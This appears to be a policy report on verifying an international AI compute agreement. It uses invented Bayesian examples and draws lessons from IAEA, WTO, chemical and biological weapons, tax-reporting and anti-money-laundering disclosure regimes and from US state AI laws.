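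The decision then passes to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 governments and normally decides by a simple majority of those voting. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of a bomb programme if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons.

Syria's case shows how inspectors can reach a finding when evidence is missing. After Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, Syria cleared the site and said the building had been military, with no nuclear purpose. It allowed the agency one visit and gave it few documents. In 2011 the inspectors concluded from the remains, satellite pictures and purchases that the building was "very likely" an undeclared reactor. The Board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security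 Council, which took no action. China and Russia had voted against the finding, and as permanent members of the Council either could veto a penalty.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel had plainly been preparing for much longer, so the vote can hardly have caused the attack. Still, governments should expect others to use a technical finding for their own purposes.

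An agreement between the United States and China could not copy this system, because two members cannot produce a majority and each has a veto in the Security Council. The two governments could instead let a joint technical staff publish what it had asked for, what it had received and how confident it was, without either government's approval. Each government would then decide whether to suspend its own obligations. In a larger agreement, members could vote on penalties but should not be able to vote to change the technical staff's statement, because a state with enough allies could then have its failure to answer removed from the record.

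### How much a refusal proves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors initially see a 5 per cent chance that C has an undeclared cluster. They estimate that a guilty company would refuse to hand over its records 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 30 per cent of the time, because innocent companies also have trade secrets and cautious lawyers.

Of 1,000 companies like C, 50 would be guilty, and 40 of those would refuse. Of the 950 innocent companies, 285 would refuse. Only 40 of the 325 companies that refuse would therefore be guilty, so C's refusal raises the probability of its guilt from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent.

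The chip balance is stronger evidence. Inspectors expect to find a gap as large as C's 3,600 missing chips in 70 per cent of guilty companies and 5 per cent of innocent ones. That leaves 28 guilty companies and about 14 innocent ones with both a refusal and a gap, so the probability of guilt is about 66 per cent.

| Starting chance | After the refusal | After the refusal and the missing chips |
|---|---|---|
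| 1% | 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 12% | 66% |
| 10% | 23% | 81% |
| 20% | 40% | 90% |

A hostile government that began at 20 per cent would be nearly certain of C's guilt, while a friendly one that began at 1 per cent would still think C probably innocent, though both had done the arithmetic correctly. Random inspections are the best source for the starting figure. Sixty that found no hidden cluster would justify starting at 1 or 2 per cent instead of 5.

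The calculation also assumes that an innocent company that refuses is no more likely than any other innocent company to have a gap in its chip count. This could easily be false. If State A's army rented a hall from C, C might refuse to show its records and also leave the army's chips out of its count. Suppose that, for reasons like this, 20 per cent of the innocent companies that refuse have a gap, instead of 5 per cent. Then 57 innocent companies would show both signs, along with the same 28 guilty ones, and the probability would be only 33 per cent.

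Iraq shows how inferring a violation from withheld information can go wrong. In January 2003 the UN inspector Hans Blix told the Security Council that Iraq's records left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, and many governments took the two facts together as strong evidence of hidden weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, largely in secret and with poor records. The secrecy and poor records explained much of the gap and Iraq's evasive answers.

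A national ban on disclosure also weakens the evidence. If State A forbids every company to answer, guilty and innocent companies all refuse, so C's refusal is not evidence of guilt. The probability that C is guilty stays at 5 per cent, and the missing chips alone raise it to only 42 per cent. Inspectors can make a refusal stronger evidence by making their request easier to accept. If they looked only at job records without names, in C's own office, perhaps 5 per cent of innocent companies would still refuse, along with 60 per cent of guilty ones. A refusal would then raise the probability from 5 to 39 per cent.

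### When to act

The right threshold for action depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If acting against an innocent C does some amount of harm, and failing to act against a guilty C does another, the parties should act when the probability of guilt is above this figure:

threshold = harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly not acting)

With invented harms on a scale of 1 to 9, the thresholds are:

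| Step | Harm if C is innocent | Harm of not taking the step if C is guilty | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation in private | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Inspection at short notice | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Penalty | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A private question does little harm to an innocent company, but a penalty could ruin it, provoke State A to retaliate and perhaps end the agreement. Waiting for better evidence usually means a delay of a few weeks. If the training run might finish in that time, the parties could stop new chip deliveries to C in the meantime, a step they can easily reverse.

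On these figures, C's refusal justifies a consultation, and the missing chips justify an inspection. Together they do not justify a penalty, because a rule that punished every company with both signs would punish 14 innocent companies for every 28 guilty ones. Better evidence could take C past the threshold for a penalty. If an accountant produced D's lease with C's guarantee attached, and that document were ten times as likely to exist if C were guilty as if it were innocent, the probability of guilt would rise from 66 to 95 per cent.

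An inspection that finds nothing would not fully clear C. If inspectors had a 60 per cent chance of finding a real cluster, an empty building would lower the probability only from 66 to 44 per cent. They would have good reason to keep asking about D, but not to announce that C had cheated.

Governments are unlikely to agree on these percentages in the middle of a dispute, so the agreement should specify in advance which events trigger which responses. For instance, a company's failure to answer within 14 days could start a consultation, and a refusal combined with a gap of more than 1,000 chips could start an inspection. The agreement should also make refusal itself a breach, because inspectors can prove that C did not answer even if they never learn whether it had anything to hide. The penalty should be modest and grow each day. The EU can already charge a company that resists an inspection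 up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

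## Judge which disclosure regimes have worked

Inspectors have to ask C for its job records because nobody has already provided them. They would depend less on C's answers if State A, its companies and their suppliers reported the main facts every year. Governments already run reporting systems for subsidies, biological laboratories, chemical plants and bank accounts, and some have worked far better than others.

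### Three measures

The participation rate is the share of those who should report that actually do. It is easy to calculate, but it gives a missing report from a small island state the same weight as one from China.

Accuracy is harder to judge because someone has to compare the reports with evidence from another source. Without that comparison, accuracy is unknown even if the forms look complete.

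A disclosure regime's effect on behaviour is the hardest thing to measure, because researchers must estimate what governments or companies would have done without the regime. Whether it has worked also depends on what its members promised. If a government reports its AI subsidies fully and accurately but then doubles them, it has met a commitment to disclose subsidies but not a commitment to limit them.

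| System | Who reports | Accuracy when checked | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO subsidy notifications | 44% of members for 2025 | Large omissions | More disclosure for a time, no clear fall in subsidies |
| Biological weapons reports | A little over half of members | Nobody has the job of checking, and the Soviet reports were false | None measured |
| Santiago Principles, a code for state funds | Funds that volunteer | Funds assess themselves | Some funds publish more |
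| Chemical weapons declarations | Nearly all members | Mostly confirmed, but Syria's was false | Over 72,000 tonnes of weapons destroyed |
| Exchange of bank data for tax | Over 100 countries, without the United States | Tax officials can match it with tax returns | Deposits in tax havens down 11 to 22%, though some money moved elsewhere |
| US income reports by employers and banks | Most large payers | 1 to 6% of income misreported, against 55% without such reports | Much better compliance |
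| Grey list of the Financial Action Task Force | Over 200 countries accept reviews | Foreign experts visit | New laws, less change in practice |
| US state AI laws | A few large developers | No required independent audit before 2028 | Too early to tell |

### Subsidy reports to the WTO

WTO members must report every subsidy limited to particular firms or industries. The latest full reports were due on 30 June 2025. Sixteen months later, 73 members had filed and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). That is 44 per cent participation, down from 77 per cent for 1995. The OECD gave a higher share of missing reports, 70 per cent, probably because it counted earlier. But many reports are still missing years later. In April 2026, 80 members had not filed their 2021 reports, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor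 Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026).

Some of these governments lack the staff to collect figures from every ministry. The WTO's secretariat offers to help them draft their reports, but only nine of the 33 members it invited to its November 2026 round had said they would come. The United States has complained that many of the missing reports would be one-line declarations that there was nothing to report, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms*. The same article gives a compliance rate of 78.7 per cent for all WTO notifications on trade in goods, so governments seem to neglect subsidies in particular. They have a reason to avoid reporting subsidies, since a report gives rivals evidence for a countervailing duty.

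China, the United States, the EU and Japan all filed reports for 2025, so the main problem for the largest economies is accuracy. USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Subsidies Enforcement Annual Report to the Congress* (2025) gives a hostile but detailed account of China's reports.

| Filed | What China reported, by the American account |
|---|---|
| 2006, 2011 and 2015 | Central government programmes only, late and with large gaps |
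| 2016 | Its first local programmes, many of which had already ended |
| 2018 | Central and local programmes, over a year late, with chips and steel among the gaps |
| 2019 | About 500 programmes, with at least two from every province |
| 2023 | Just over 150 programmes, mostly social welfare or others it did not need to report |

In April 2020 the United States asked China for the legal texts behind certain chip and fishing subsidies. When it joined the WTO, China had agreed to supply such texts within 45 days, but by January 2025 the United States had received none of them. The United States also says China is the only member that refuses to answer any question about a programme missing from its own report. That rule would help State A, which could avoid questions about the loan it most wants to hide by leaving it out of its report.

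China's commerce ministry disagrees. A spokesman quoted in *The Problem of Insufficient Notifications* (2018), a trade law blog post, pointed out that the 2016 report covered 100 local programmes in 19 provinces and three cities, and insisted that China had met its obligations in good faith. The reports are also of some use to researchers. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2026) uses a database built from them and finds that direct fiscal support has stayed at around 0.8 per cent of GDP since 2008. *Red Ink*, a 2022 study by the American think tank CSIS, put Chinese industrial support at 1.7 per cent of GDP or more in 2019. CSIS also counted cheap credit and state investment funds, so the gap between the two figures does not measure what China left out. But it does suggest that a researcher who relied on reported grants and tax breaks would miss much of the money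 that flows through banks and funds like B and F.

A WTO member that suspects another of leaving subsidies out of its reports can raise the omission with that government and then file a "counter-notification" with the WTO's subsidies committee. USTR's *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs* announced the first American use of this procedure against the two countries, in October 2011. At the time, China had filed one report in ten years, and India's first in nearly a decade covered three programmes. When the United States filed its third counter-notification against China in 2015, China had still not reported hundreds of the subsidies listed in the earlier ones (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2016). The United States filed a fourth, on fishing subsidies, in 2016.

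China's reports grew longer over those years, so the pressure may have helped. American lawsuits at the WTO probably helped too, but the short 2023 report suggests that the improvement did not last. The committee can also ask five independent experts whether a measure is a subsidy. By January 2025 nobody had done so, and the challenge inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention have also gone unused.

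In November 2018 the United States, the EU, Japan, Argentina and Costa Rica proposed to penalise WTO members that filed required reports late. A member whose report was a year late would have lost the right to chair WTO bodies and paid a surcharge on its budget contribution, provisionally 5 per cent. After two years the WTO would have labelled it an "Inactive Member" and let it speak only after all the other members. Developing countries could have avoided these penalties by explaining what help they needed.

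The United States removed even these mild penalties in the ninth revision of its proposal, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO members praise revamped U.S. transparency proposal*. India, Cuba and the African Group had by then made a rival proposal, as CSIS's *Transparency at the WTO* explains. Even after the penalties were removed, India and the African Group objected that the U.S. plan might create new obligations, Inside U.S. Trade later reported. An American proposal from 2011 to set deadlines for answering questions was also weakened, and by 2024 it asked only for "best efforts" to reply within 90 days.

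The subject is now part of wider talks on WTO reform, where members were still discussing transparency in October 2026 (WTO, 2026). Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) says the talks aim for some kind of outcome in 2028, but suggests that members are mostly keeping the discussion going until political conditions allow more progress.

Reporting under a newer agreement, the WTO's treaty on fisheries subsidies, has also started slowly. By May 2026, 119 members had accepted the treaty, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Fisheries Subsidy Panel Holds First Meet*. When its committee held its first review in October, it had 34 notifications, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). Even if each came from a different member, fewer than 30 per cent had reported.

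The WTO decides by consensus, so members who file late can block any penalty for doing so. An AI agreement should therefore include deadlines and penalties from the start, while governments still want something in return for signing.

### Germ laboratories and sovereign funds

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports since 1987. The reports cover high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The convention had 190 members in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict. In recent years, a little over half have reported. Outsiders can read a report only if the state agrees, according to *CBM Report Submissions* by the convention's Implementation Support Unit.

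Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, call the reports that states file under the Biological Weapons Convention a promising tool held back by low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access and a shortage of people to analyse them. The Soviet Union filed from the first year but left out Biopreparat's weapons work, and nobody was responsible for checking its reports. In 1992 Russia used the same forms to admit to a past programme. Transparency was still on the agenda of the convention's working group in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025).

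The Santiago Principles are even softer, since funds join voluntarily and assess themselves. A group of governments with sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, agreed on the 24 principles in 2008, when Western politicians worried that such funds were buying companies for political reasons. Under the principles, a fund should explain its legal basis, governance and investment policy, and disclose if it invests for non-financial reasons.

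The code has had some effect. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, long one of the most secretive funds, helped draft it and published its first annual review in 2010. Within a few years, the fund moved from near the bottom to the middle of a scoreboard kept by Edwin Truman, an economist at the Peterson Institute. But it might have opened up anyway, to reassure the countries where it wanted to invest.

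The principles would reveal little about State A. They define a sovereign fund as one that invests at least partly abroad, so a fund that backs only companies at home, such as China's Big Fund, falls outside them. A fund inside the definition doesn't have to list its holdings, so F could follow all 24 principles without mentioning H or C.

### Declarations that inspectors can test

Chemical weapons declarations do better on all three measures, mainly because inspectors visit the declared sites. Eight countries declared stockpiles totaling about 72,300 tonnes, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under OPCW verification, while no purely voluntary system has a comparable result.

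Syria is the worst known failure. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. But inspectors soon found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had reported none, and Syria kept changing its account to explain them. An attack in April 2017 again used sarin. When Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about the declaration were still open.

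Verification in Syria led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and established within about two years that the country's declaration was incomplete, although it did not make Syria honest. By contrast, nobody could test the Soviet biological reports for five years.

Inspection works less well on what a state has not declared. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. An AI register could fail in the same way if inspectors confirmed that every listed data centre was correctly declared, but D kept its chips at a site that wasn't listed.

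### Banks that report on their customers

In third-party reporting, someone other than the person doing an activity, such as a supplier or bank, reports on it. The largest international example is the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014. Banks in more than 100 countries identify accounts that belong to foreigners and send their own tax authority the owner's name, the balance and the income. That authority passes the data to the owner's home country every year. In 2023 governments exchanged data on about 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion, according to the OECD.

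Several economists have compared foreign deposits in tax havens before and after the exchange began. O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, in a 2019 paper for the OECD, estimated that the exchange cut these deposits by 22 per cent. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) estimated a fall of 11.5 per cent. The two studies covered different countries and periods, and the true effect may well lie between these figures.

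Some offshore money escaped reporting under the Common Reporting Standard. Casi and colleagues saw deposits shift towards the United States, which collects data on its own citizens' foreign accounts but has not joined the standard. Bomare and Le Guern Herry found that people who had used havens bought property in Britain, since the standard did not cover real estate. They estimated that about a quarter of the money that left the havens went into property. Langenmayr and Zyska found that deposits in havens rose after a country began to sell citizenship. A purchased citizenship can lead a bank to report an account to the wrong government.

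Offshore tax evasion nevertheless fell by a factor of roughly three, according to the *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* from the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris. The report estimates that households still hold offshore wealth worth about 10 per cent of world GDP, much as they did ten years earlier, but that the share escaping tax has dropped from nearly all of it to about a quarter.

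Banks do not have to report accounts that belong to governments or to bodies that governments wholly own, because such owners rarely evade income tax. Inspectors looking for state money would therefore get no report from a foreign bank about F's account. An AI agreement that copied these rules would need to change them so that banks report such accounts.

### What the tax gap shows

American tax figures give the clearest evidence that third-party reports improve accuracy. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates how much income people fail to report and groups the results by the information it can get from third parties. These are its projections for 2022.

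| Income | What others report | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The employer reports them and withholds tax | 1% |
| Pensions, interest and dividends | The payer reports them | 6% |
| Partnership income and capital gains | Others report part of the information | 15% |
| Sole traders' profits, rents and farm income | Little or nothing | 55% |

A Danish experiment makes it less likely that part of the difference arises because people who want to cheat choose self-employment. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax authority to audit a random sample of taxpayers. Evasion was well under 1 per cent for income that a third party reported and about 40 per cent for income that people reported themselves. Many taxpayers in the sample had both kinds of income and were honest about the income that officials could check.

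People also cheat on whatever line remains unchecked. In Ecuador, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied firms that had reported less revenue than their customers' records implied. When the tax authority wrote to them, they raised their reported revenue, but they also raised their reported costs by about 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. C might respond to chip makers' reports by admitting every delivery and then claiming that more chips had broken, so the agreement would have to require proof of breakages as well.

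### Who could report on AI companies

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes such a system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would check the notice before giving access. At first, this would apply only to large training runs. The board notes that airlines and banks already check their customers on behalf of governments. It also warns that a developer could avoid some kinds of check by renting capacity in another country, as C did through D.

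Chip makers and cloud firms are the obvious reporters, but banks and power companies could help too.

| Supplier | What it knows | Its independence from governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Who received how many chips | Mostly private, but China's Big Fund owns part of SMIC |
| Cloud firms | Who rents how much, and for how long | Mostly private in the United States, while state telecom firms run large clouds in China |
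| Banks | Who paid, who guaranteed the debt | State banks make most corporate loans in China |
| Power companies | How much a site draws, day and night | State-owned in China and France, mostly private in the United States |

Tax reporting works because an employer has little to gain from hiding a worker's wages and would have to lie in its own accounts to do it. An AI supplier under State A's control may be in a very different position, depending on who is hiding the chips. If C is deceiving State A, the state's power company has good reason to report an unexplained load. If State A is behind the deception, an official can tell the power company to leave the load out of its reports.

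Suppose inspectors see a 5 per cent chance of a hidden site, and an independent power company would notice and report one 80 per cent of the time. A report showing nothing unusual lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. If the company takes orders from State A and would report the site only 10 per cent of the time, the same report lowers it only to 4.5 per cent, so inspectors learn little from it. But if a state-controlled company reports an unexplained load, inspectors should take it very seriously, because the company had nothing to gain by inventing one.

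An agreement should therefore treat reports from suppliers that State A controls as part of State A's own declaration, and require at least one report from outside the country for every large site. Foreign chip makers can provide this in most countries. For chips made in China, the nearest equivalent is a report from the foreign companies that sell chipmaking machines, which know roughly how much a plant can produce.

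Large American developers raise a similar problem with no state involved. Google designs its own chips and trains its models in its own data centres, so there is no outside cloud firm to report on it. Broadcom, TSMC and the local power company still could.

Suppliers will object that customer lists are secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes software that both sides inspect and then run on private data, so that each learns only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this together. In principle, such software could compare a cloud firm's records with developers' declarations and show inspectors only the mismatches. Harack thinks today's protected chips are probably good enough for commercial secrets, but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

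### A list that costs money

Suppliers help when someone is hiding a fact, but peer pressure is more useful when a government admits that its rules are weak and doesn't fix them. The Financial Action Task Force sends experts from other countries to review each government's laws and practice on money laundering. It places countries with serious gaps on a public "grey list" until they complete an agreed plan. The list carries no formal penalty, but banks treat a listed country's customers as riskier.

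Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing cuts the foreign capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Other estimates are smaller. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records of payments between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Countries often enter the list when their economies are already in trouble, so the effect of listing is hard to isolate. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024 and still attracted record foreign investment in 2023.

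The effect on laws is better established. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than similar unlisted countries. Pakistan, listed from 2018 to 2022, had to complete 34 tasks to get off the list. During that time, its courts convicted the militant leader Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism, after earlier cases against him had failed.

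Practice has changed less than the law. By the task force's own count, the share of countries whose laws satisfied it rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But Findley and colleagues found that over roughly the same period, it became no harder for the average customer to find an agent willing to set up an untraceable company. A government can pass a law in a month to satisfy reviewers, but enforcing it means paying inspectors for years and annoying business owners who vote or donate.

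A list similar to the grey list could work on countries that host rented chips, because a government that wants foreign data centres would not want cloud firms and insurers to see its name there. It would have little effect on the United States or China, which no bank can easily avoid. Neither country has ever been on the grey list, although American rules on company ownership were weak for years.

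### What the American AI laws reveal

Three American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report on themselves. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish staff who report certain dangers. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for an incident report. Illinois's law takes effect the same day and adds yearly audits by independent experts from 2028. In July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits.

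These laws bind private companies directly, so nobody has to prove that a developer acts for a government. They also penalize false statements, and California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. An AI agreement could use the published safety plans as a baseline and ask for copies of incident reports, which otherwise stay with state officials. China already requires companies to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public, so both governments have some records they could exchange.

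The thresholds would exempt important developers. Based on Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models probably used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic would still be covered if it had ever trained a larger model, but a newcomer that reached the same capability with less computing power might not be. The revenue test is worse for finding state-backed firms, because investment does not count as revenue. A laboratory that was financed by a state fund and gave its models away could spend billions without having to produce a safety plan.

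The laws also require almost no disclosure of state support. They were written to show how companies manage risk, so they don't cover government loans, guarantees or contracts. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and none of the three laws would have required the companies to disclose them. New York's law comes closest, because it requires large developers to register and identify their main owners. That could reveal that a foreign fund holds a large stake, but not the price it paid.

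The federal government may not let these laws stand either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. If Washington wants to offer such reports to another country, Congress would have to put the reporting duties into federal law. It could then also ask companies about government funding, government shareholders and suppliers of computing power, and base the duty to report on how much computing a company uses rather than on its revenue.
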